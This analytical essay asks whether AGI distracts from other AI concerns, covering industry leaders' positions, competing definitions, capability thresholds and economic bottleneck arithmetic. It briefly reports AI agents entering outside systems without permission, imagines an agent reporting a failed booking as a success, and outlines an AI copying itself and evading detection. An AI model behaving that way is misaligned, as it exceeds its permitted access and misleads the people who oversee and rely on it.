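# Is Artificial General Intelligence a Distraction in the Debate about AI Risk?

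## What people mean when they call AGI a red herring

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Several leading AI companies aim to build it, and much of the argument about AI risk concerns whether people will keep control of such systems and how fast the world will change once they exist. Some founders, scholars and officials call AGI a red herring, meaning that it draws attention away from questions they consider more important, such as who controls AI, which countries depend on which companies, and how the technology affects industry and work.

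Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French AI company Mistral in 2023 and runs it, has often argued that AGI is a red herring, though parts of his argument have changed. On 20 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked him about the warnings of two American rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI had just proposed an international agency for AI, modelled on the one for atomic energy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a 19,000-word essay that discussed, among other things, AI that escapes human control. Mensch answered that such warnings were mostly "distraction tactics" and the extreme risks still "science fiction", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, an English account of the interview. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ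 ΝΕΑ, gives the same account. Mensch expected the danger to come from mass influence on how people think and vote, and he noted that the people giving the warnings own the tools that could be used for it.

In June he wrote on LinkedIn that AI was about to become the world's main source of power, as oil had been in the twentieth century. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* reported the remark alongside that week's news of a US government order that had led Anthropic to withdraw its best models worldwide.

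A person can call AGI a distraction and still think AI is a big deal, because AGI is only one kind of AI.

### The terms and the two views

Definitions of AGI differ, and a system could meet one without meeting another. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026) describes AGI as a theorised system that would match or surpass human intellectual abilities in all domains. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

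Strong AGI and superintelligence are stricter terms than AGI. Strong AGI is AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. AGI can fall well short of strong AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI within a couple of years. He expects it to be "jagged", able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer but much better at some than at others. Such a system might count as AGI and still be unable to run a laboratory or a company unaided. The scenarios in which people lose control mostly assume something closer to strong AGI.

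The normal-technology view holds that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries adopt and build on, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer. Economists usually say that the benefits of such technologies come slowly, because firms have to reorganize their work around them. On this view, AI is powerful, but its effects will unfold over decades and remain open to human control. The name comes from "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the view's main defenders, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

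The rapid-transformation view is that AI will probably automate AI research and then change the world within years. The AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the scenario "AI 2027" offer the most detailed version. Some heads of AI companies hold a similar view. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand report in *France's AI Power Trio Macron, Mensch & LeCun Play the India Summit* that Amodei told the New Delhi summit that systems that outperform humans at most tasks may be only years away. In September 2026, leaders of three of the largest AI companies told the UN Security Council that AI might soon improve itself and escape human control.

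### Four claims in one

People who call AGI a red herring may be asserting any of these:

1. AGI is a poor concept, too loose to plan around.
2. AI will not transform the world in the feared way, through a sudden break or a loss of human control.
3. Talk of AGI crowds out other problems that need the same attention, money or political time.
4. Geopolitical and industrial questions should come first.

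These claims call for different evidence, so it matters which one a speaker means. A claim about whether AI will slip out of control is a forecast about a technology. Whether talk of AGI crowds out other issues is a question about newspapers, legislatures and funders, and a researcher could start to answer it by counting articles and hearings, without knowing how a neural network works. Putting geopolitics first is partly a value judgement, so two people with the same forecast can disagree about it.

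Some people accept one of these claims and reject another. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, presented the International AI Safety Report at the New Delhi summit on the same day that Mensch gave his interview. Das reported in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio now considers the idea of AI reaching human level "meaningless", because real systems will be very weak in some ways and dangerous in others. Bengio therefore agrees that AGI is a poor concept, but he doesn't find this reassuring, as people often do. If AI never reaches human level at a single moment, dangerous abilities may already exist, and the right response is to test for them.

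Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also dislikes the concept, but for a more optimistic reason. He thinks AI has already reached AGI for many tasks, and would rather ask whether it does useful and profitable work. A columnist in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter, and he may be right* agreed about the term but added the complaint about crowding out, which Huang's remark doesn't imply. The columnist argued that a fixation on AGI may make regulators' work harder while voice-cloning scams and phishing continue.

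Others find AGI a clear enough idea but think it is far off. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said in New Delhi that machines will eventually surpass humans across the board, though possibly not in his lifetime. He also thinks the talk is harmful. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ notes his warning that stories of existential risk can serve as a pretext for rules that favour companies already in the lead. But this harm does not follow from the timeline. Someone could share LeCun's doubts and regard AGI talk as idle but harmless, much as speculation about fusion power does not obviously stop anyone from building wind farms.

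Mistral's leaders show the opposite combination. Guillaume Lample, its co-founder and chief scientist, said in May 2026 that AGI or superintelligence would probably arrive very soon, and that Europe would be badly off without access to it. tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*, the Croatian report that quotes Lample, attributes to Mensch, the chief executive, the view that Europe must develop AGI and superintelligence for its own security. Mensch nevertheless calls the warnings about AGI a diversion. These views are compatible, since one can believe a technology is coming and still think that rivals exaggerate its dangers for gain.

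But people at least sometimes discuss AGI and dependence together, which is a problem for the idea that one crowds out the other. Lample used the prospect of AGI to get people to think about European dependence, the subject that AGI is supposed to push aside. Altman did something similar at the New Delhi summit, where he said that concentrating AI in one country or company could lead to ruin.

### How Mensch's position has moved

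In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that the rhetoric around AGI was about creating God and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*, covered the interview and also noted his remark that workers would have to retrain in about two years, whereas earlier revolutions had allowed about ten. On 28 May 2026 his company, Mistral, announced that it was working towards AGI.

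His answer on loss of control changed much less. He told AFP on the day of the announcement that there was "absolutely no sense" in the idea of AGI running amok, because Mistral always deploys its systems where it can unplug them. He repeated the point on France Inter on 8 October, saying that AI is still software running on physical machines that its operators can disconnect, as ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA y prevé cambios* (2026) reported.

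This is a fair point about a system in its owner's data centre, but it is weaker for the models Mistral is best known for. Mistral publishes the trained parameters of many of its models (making them "open-weight") so that customers can run them on their own computers and no foreign government can turn them off. Mistral cannot turn those copies off either. Each operator can still turn off its own copy, if it notices something wrong and wants to stop it.

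By the autumn Mensch was also conceding more about the systems themselves. During the summer Anthropic and the Australian government had confirmed cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got into outside computer systems without permission. In a television interview on 29 September he said that the American safety debate had served as cover for some competitors' negligence. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* points out that he did not call the problem invented. He accepted that agents with many tools do unexpected things, and wanted companies to build better monitoring and containment instead of slowing down. This criticism is much narrower than "science fiction". He still disagrees with his rivals about the remedy and about the cause of the failures, which he blames on poor design and supervision.

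Mensch has also changed which problem he thinks AGI talk hides. In February it was influence over voters. In October, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, it was concentration, with two or three companies exporting a technology that creates most of the world's growth and Europe dependent on the United States. He argued that those companies have spent so much that they gain from telling the world AI is too dangerous for anyone else to deploy. Mistral sells the alternative, so it gains from the opposite message. Both worries are about a few firms holding too much power, so the shift may be one of emphasis. Still, it is hard to test whether AGI talk crowds out a problem until the speaker settles on which problem.

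### The dispute of 2023

Others made this complaint before Mensch did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru replied that imagined future dangers were drawing attention away from the harm AI companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data and producing a flood of synthetic media.

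At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, 28 countries signed a declaration acknowledging the risks of the most advanced AI. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. By the New Delhi summit, the organisers meant to shift the focus away from safety, according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?* Pajot (2024), writing for the French institute Ifri, gave one chapter a title that translates as "between real and fantasised risks".

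Mensch argues, as the critics did in 2023, that extinction is the wrong subject, but his purpose is different, and a reader who sided with them might agree with him about little else. Bender and Gebru wanted governments to hold AI companies to account for harm to particular people. Mensch wants Europe to have AI companies of its own, and he distrusts regulation as a way of getting them. He testified under oath to a commission of inquiry of the French National Assembly in May 2026 that rules in technology favour big firms, which can afford to comply (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

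### Why "not transformative" does not mean "unimportant"

The claim that AGI is a red herring often gets mixed up with a stronger claim, that AI is mostly hype. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a vague term that comes with promises of endless abundance and helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private capital and public money. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, describes language models as "deeply flawed imitators" and thinks society has bet about a trillion dollars on a confusion. Mensch would agree with some of this, especially about motives. But his own case depends on AI being very valuable, because if it were mostly hype, Europe would have little reason to worry about depending on American models.

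He told the National Assembly that Mistral's own use of AI costs the equivalent of 10% of its wage bill. He expected the whole of Europe to reach that share in three to four years, spending about a trillion euros that would leave the continent if Europe imported the technology. He also predicted that within five years Europe would need about one kilowatt of computing power per person, or 400 gigawatts in total. At the 50 billion dollars per gigawatt he quoted, that would require 20 trillion dollars of investment. He said Europe had to start investing at once because in two years it would be too late.

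These figures are rough and inconsistent, and they come from a man with something to sell. He said the same 400 gigawatts would bring in about 8 trillion a year, eight times the spending he had just derived from the wage bill. He also extrapolated from an AI company to the whole continent, while granting that such a company adopts AI faster than others do. The figures are weak evidence about Europe's future, but they make clear how important he thinks the technology is. He was still pressing the point at a Berlin summit in November 2026, where he called it a "complete trap" for Europe to build industrial AI on top of other countries' models, according to DC News' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*.

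Mensch also fits the normal-technology view only in part. He shares its confidence that people will stay in control, but he expects faster change: two years to retrain, three or four for a tenth of the wage bill, and, in the October interview, jobs that change "quite deeply" within five. The claim that AI will not transform the world in the feared way is therefore about both speed and control, and Mensch mostly disagrees with the part about speed.

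## Whether AGI is too vague to guide policy

The argument that AGI is too vague to guide policy has two premises. The first is that a policy aimed at an event needs an observable threshold, so that people can tell when the event has happened. The second is that AGI has no such threshold. If both are true, governments should not organise policy around AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of this argument in "AGI is not a milestone" (2025), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that if AGI were as momentous as people suppose, its arrival would be obvious under any definition. They therefore think the usual sceptical objection, that nobody agrees on what AGI means, is correct but misses the point. OpenAI had just released o3, a model trained to search the web and use other software as it reasons. Some commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others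 saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that if a company announced AGI, nobody would have reason to do anything differently.

### The comparison with the atomic bomb

AI companies often treat AGI as a goal, the way the Manhattan Project treated the atomic bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bomb made sense as a goal for two reasons that don't apply to AGI. Its explosion left no doubt that it worked, and it had immediate effects, helping to end the Second World War quickly and then changing relations between states for decades. They think no level of AI capability matters much more than the levels just below and above it, and they expect any economic effects to come only after decades of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use.

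The vagueness of AGI is a good argument against a government funding a race to build it, since the government couldn't know how much to spend or when to stop. It is a weaker argument against preparing for AGI. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, when physicists did not yet know whether anyone could build a bomb.

The US Congress has done something similar for AGI. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law, it ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", with a report due by 31 January 2027. Congress defined "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" in that section but not AGI. The omission is awkward, but nothing in the section takes effect when AGI arrives, so the committee can study forecasts and adversaries without deciding what would count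 as AGI. A policy that starts or ends when AGI is reached needs an observable threshold, but planning can begin without one.

### Three kinds of definition

When Jasmine Sun wrote *agi (disambiguation)*, she found little agreement among the leading laboratories about what they were trying to build. She has collected more than 20 definitions of AGI and related ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor sort such definitions by whether they describe a system's effects on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour on tests.

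OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects, as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that anything meeting this definition would matter enormously. But they think it describes the state of the world, so it is a mistake to test a machine for it in a laboratory. Suppose a model knows more medicine than any researcher. Whether it outperforms researchers at their jobs depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people should not and will not do. A change in the law could therefore make the same model count as AGI.

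What counts as "most economically valuable work" also changes over time. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheaper and accounts for less of the value of all work, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. A system could outperform people at most of the economically valuable work of 2026 but not at most of that of 2036.

One way to fix the definition is to base it on what a system could do if people allowed it to. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can simulate messy real work well enough to test this, so we would find out only after firms had tried the system across the economy, which is too late for a warning. But this is a problem of measurement, and only a partial one, since an employer can give a model a month of real software bugs to fix and compare its results with the staff's.

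Other researchers define AGI by a system's internal workings, such as whether it understands causes, plans, and learns new skills as people do. These are hard to observe, so the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, was meant as a substitute. But developers keep building systems that pass such tests without these humanlike workings. This kind of definition is also too strict for policy. AI's abilities are uneven, so it could transform the economy long before it resembled a human mind in every respect.

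Most definitions rely on tests. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science to define parity between human and machine intelligence. This standard is too weak, because developers can train systems to do well on the tests without making them much more useful.

If AGI is defined by its effects, the definition describes something important, but policymakers can't tell whether a system meets it until those effects have occurred, which is too late. They could apply a definition based on test scores in time, but the scores may not measure anything that matters.

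### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a large financial stake in how AGI was defined. For years their partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the attempts to make the clause workable. According to documents reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is easier to check than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it has little to do with why people worry about AGI, since a very good advertising system might meet it.

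Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, a panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so (Microsoft, 2025). The agreement also limited how much computing power, a measurable quantity, Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before a declaration. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

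We can't conclude that the panel would have failed, because the companies said they wanted predictability and had other commercial reasons to renegotiate. But the threshold is a poor one to write into law, given that two willing companies with good lawyers chose to abandon it.

### Traps for researchers

A vague goal can do damage before anyone writes a law. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

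- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they share a goal.
- Supercharging bad science: when a goal is vague, researchers can present almost any result as progress towards it, and critics struggle to refute them.
- Presuming value-neutrality: developers treat the choice of which abilities to build as purely technical, though it depends on what they think is worth having.
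- Goal lottery: luck and incentives settle the goal. The examples include OpenAI's focus on economic value and the chase for top scores on popular tests.
- Generality debt: calling a system "general" lets its makers put off deciding what it is for. Engineers then find it hard to test, because they can't say what its normal operating conditions are.
- Normalized exclusion: the people a system will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its design, and the cost of computing power keeps most universities out as well.

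They recommend that researchers instead pursue many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They are writing about research, but the illusion of consensus is an obvious danger in politics too. Two ministers could sign the same declaration about AGI while one is thinking of a good office assistant and the other of a machine that runs laboratories.

The paper also concedes that contested terms are not bad in themselves, and cites the view that disagreement about privacy helps the idea adapt as technology changes. Legislatures have passed privacy laws for decades without settling what privacy is, by defining and regulating something narrower, such as personal data.

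Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that AGI just needs a better definition. They discuss a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind to grade AI by levels, as engineers grade self-driving cars, and admit that such work might avoid some of the traps. They still want to drop AGI as a goal, partly because they think the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. They may be right, but this is a claim about how people react to words, and they support it with examples rather than measurements.

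Some critics would object to the concept of AGI even if everyone agreed on a definition. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, question whether humans are general. If they aren't, "everything a human can do" is an odd target for a machine.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego published a comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), and argued that it does. They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They conceded that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But in passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argued that people can recognise clear cases: humans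 have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, however well it calculates.

They proposed to judge machines as we judge other people, by accumulating evidence from behaviour. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, described their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the leading models had passed the lower two tiers, and that this was enough to count as general intelligence. On their account, a system can be generally intelligent without being perfect, having a body, making a profit or setting its own goals.

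In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accused Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They wrote that the term had meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on tests don't establish. They cited an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often agreed with the people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident answers. They also cited an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that automation by AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. These studies date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, but the objection about reliability does not depend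 on them.

In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin also pointed out that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do and not by what they are made of. These points matter much less for safety than for the question of whether machines think, because a look-up table that broke into a bank would do just as much harm as an intelligent system that did the same.

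Both sides of the Nature exchange considered much the same systems but disagreed about which abilities the term "AGI" should require. A regulator who learned that one side had won would still not know what to do next. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI is not something to act on.

Huang took a similar view on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026). An analyst asked what would happen to demand for chips if AI began to improve itself and OpenAI reached AGI by the end of the year. Huang answered that demand would grow further, and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He said AI was already improving itself in a loose sense, because an agent can update its file of instructions after each task and do better next time.

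Huang was dismissing two ideas, and the second deserves more care. An agent that edits its own instructions is much more modest than an AI that designs a better AI. An AI that could do that would be a big change, and researchers can look for it directly, for instance by measuring how much of a laboratory's research its models can do. Huang's preferred measures, useful work and profit, would be little help with safety, and TechRadar's columnist noted that scams are profitable too.

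### Naming the dangerous abilities

People who worry about AI can accept nearly all of this and reply that they can describe the danger precisely without the term "AGI". They can name the abilities that concern them, such as automating AI research, finding flaws in software or helping someone design a weapon, and set a threshold for each.

AI companies already do this. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to track biological, chemical and cybersecurity abilities and AI's ability to improve itself. Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

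In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out abilities at this level. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which the model's safety report described as OpenAI's first to reach Critical. Nobody had to decide whether Astra was AGI before the company responded. It isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and monitored its use of tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

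These thresholds are vague too. Someone has to judge what counts as "many" systems or a "new" kind of attack, and in this case the company judged its own model and stood to gain from releasing it. Anthropic has had similar trouble. Anthropic (2026) revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, after more than two years of using capability thresholds, and acknowledged that they had not served as the clear industry-wide signals it had hoped for. It issued three more versions by the end of May, the last of which changed one of the thresholds.

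Even so, a vague threshold for a specific ability is much more useful than a vague threshold for AGI. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by trying a model on real software in a closed network, and a company can take precautions while some uncertainty remains, as OpenAI did in August. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that company frameworks using such thresholds also gave legislators a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

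### A mathematician that can't book a flight

AI has settled several famous open problems this year, and a system could plausibly be better than any human at mathematics but regularly fail at routine errands. Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the "AI 2027" forecasters discussed a similar case in a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They all thought that AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient time, but an AI might fail to navigate the airline's website, book nothing and report that it had succeeded.

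Whether such a system is AGI depends on the definition:

| Definition | Is the system AGI? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No, because too much valuable work involves routine tasks |
| The contract test that Willison describes | Only if it could earn about $100 billion in profit |
| Metaculus's exam questions | Probably, if it is as good at physics and computer science |
| Chen and colleagues | Perhaps, since they allow for gaps and errors |
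| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | No, because it is unreliable outside tests |
| Strong AGI | No, because top humans can run errands |

A security official could ignore the table and ask whether the system can break into a power company's network. The failed errands would not answer that question, because finding software flaws, like proving theorems, benefits from long chains of exact reasoning, and an attacker can check at once whether an attempt has worked. The system might be dangerous in a skilled criminal's hands years before it could be trusted to plan a holiday.

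The errands do matter for loss of control. A system that gets lost on an airline's website would probably struggle to copy itself to other computers, pay for them and avoid detection for months. Those feats require combining many ordinary skills and recovering from mistakes, and a list of separate thresholds could miss the point at which a system can do this. This is a good reason to keep a general concept such as strong AGI, even if nobody can measure it exactly. In the joint essay, Asterisk's contributors from both camps used the concept to agree that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

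Governments would therefore do better to attach legal duties to specific abilities, with tests for each, than to wait for someone to declare that AGI has arrived. But the term's vagueness is no reason to expect dangerous abilities to arrive late or be easy to control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that improves itself, and they note that such AI could come before AGI or long after it. They are confident that people will stay in control because they think AI spreads slowly and people can limit what a capable system has the power to do, not because the term is vague.

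## The case that AI is valuable but will change the world slowly

"AI as Normal Technology", which Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025 with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI can change the economy only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it. It also argues that people can decide how much power to give an AI system, however capable it becomes. If both claims are true, it matters fairly little when a laboratory builds AGI, and governments should pay more attention to what hospitals, banks and ministries do with AI afterwards.

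Readers often take "normal" to mean "unimpressive", and the authors have spent much of the time since then correcting them. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI a transformative technology in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with the rapid-transformation view over bottlenecks, the slowest necessary steps in a process, which limit its overall speed however fast the other steps become.

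### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its economic effects into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides hosted by the World Bank, gives each stage its own measure and its own speed limits:

| Stage | Example from programming | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
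| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliability and the last details |
| Early use | People making simple apps | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

The limit on methods is the weakest. The authors cite research suggesting that crowded fields make it harder for new ideas to catch on, and note that AI researchers have relied on one design, the transformer, for most of a decade. This evidence is not very convincing after a year in which AI settled famous mathematical problems. But their argument doesn't depend on it, because they think the later stages would be slow even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

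For products, they compare two systems that learned by practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and the data from those drives helps engineers improve the software. That took more than two decades because developers can't let cars crash repeatedly in order to learn. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry.

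Early use of AI is easy to overestimate. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, about two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most of those people used AI rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old, but the distinction between trying a tool and relying on it still matters.

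Adaptation is the slowest stage, and electrification is the authors' main example of it. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned all the machines through shafts and belts. When electricity came, owners replaced only the engine and gained little. The gains came when they realised that they could send electric power wherever they wanted and lay out the factory in the order of the work. They also had to hire, train and manage people differently. Narayanan said in a keynote to a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), that all this took about 40 years. He thinks that AI's equivalent has hardly begun, even in software companies.

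AI could take effect faster than electricity did. Electrification required factory owners to put up new buildings, and many waited for the old ones to wear out. A firm can start using an AI model immediately over its existing internet connection, and can use it to help plan the reorganisation. New firms may not need to reorganise at all. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion in 2026, suggested that companies built around AI from the start could leave to AI much of the judgement that existing firms reserve for people. Computers and the internet are closer precedents than electricity, and their effects also took decades, but none of these technologies could do office work by itself.

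### Why test scores are a poor guide to usefulness

People who expect rapid change often cite how quickly AI's test scores have risen. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the scores measure progress in methods, and that people mistake them for progress in products. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and barely covers the skills lawyers need that are hard to examine, such as choosing a strategy for a client.

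They think this problem is general. A test needs answers that somebody can mark, so the easier a task is to test, the less it tends to resemble the work that professionals find difficult. They would rather build the product and see whether professionals do better with it. As of 2025, such trials usually found a modest benefit.

Even a test on real data can mislead. Epic, an American hospital software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis well in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, but it didn't help doctors who hadn't suspected it yet.

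In his keynote, Narayanan added that tests of AI agents usually don't measure reliability. Two agents could both score 70% on a test. If one always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it those and have people do the rest. If the other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team measured how consistent agents were, how well they coped with small changes, whether they could detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures did. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

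These are good reasons not to use an AI's exam results to predict what will happen to a profession. They apply less to mathematics and computer hacking, where an unreliable agent can keep trying until something works.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as it did before. If the old process took one unit of time, the new one takes 1 − *p* for the unchanged part and *p*/*s* for the faster part. The whole process therefore speeds up by

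1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When *s* is very large, *p*/*s* is close to zero, and almost all the remaining time is spent on the unchanged part. Automating 90% of a process therefore makes it at most ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% still takes a tenth of the original time.

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times as fast | Overall gain if it is instant |
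|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Software engineering offers a rough check on the claim that AI will change the world slowly. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides an engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, fitting it into a customer's systems and answering for it if it fails. Narayanan told Persuasion that each part is about a third of the work. He and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software.

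If engineers execute eight times as fast and executing was a third of their work, the formula predicts 41% more releases. It predicts 30% if executing was about 26% of the work. This is a decent fit for such a crude model, though lines of code are a poor measure of speed. Agents may write longer programs than people do, and each release may contain more than it used to.

Someone who expects rapid change can accept the formula but dispute the value of *p*. In the table, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% lifts the ceiling from 10 to 100, so the last few per cent of a job can matter more than everything automated before them. The authors think people will keep a substantial share of the work. They forecast that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can make it too, so firms will compete on decisions that are still too hard for AI. They also think someone must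 be accountable for the product, and that societies can insist on this by law even if AI becomes reliable enough to make it unnecessary. This second argument depends on what legislators choose to do.

The formula also describes only how long one job takes, and AI might help by running many at once. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and ten to test. Instant discovery would cut the total from fifteen years to ten. But AI could also supply better candidates, so that fewer trials failed, and more candidates to test at the same time, if researchers could find enough patients.

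Kapoor and colleagues also discuss medicine. They complain that people who spot a bottleneck such as clinical trials tend to stop there, when they should ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. Their essay announces STABL, a non-profit they started partly to work on such questions. This is sensible, but it weakens the forecast. If AI will take decades to change the world because institutions are slow, then successful reforms to speed up institutions would shorten that time.

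### Acemoglu's estimate and what came after

Economists have done a similar calculation for the whole economy. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years, meaning how much an economy produces from the labour and capital it uses. *AI Economics* (2026) sets out the formula behind such estimates, which rests on a result called Hulten's theorem:

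productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × labour's share of costs × saving per task

Acemoglu used these inputs:

- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by the wages people earn for them.
- Firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years. This figure came from a study of computer vision.
- Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of those tasks.
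- AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of each task. This was the average from two experiments with early language models, one on writing and one on customer support.

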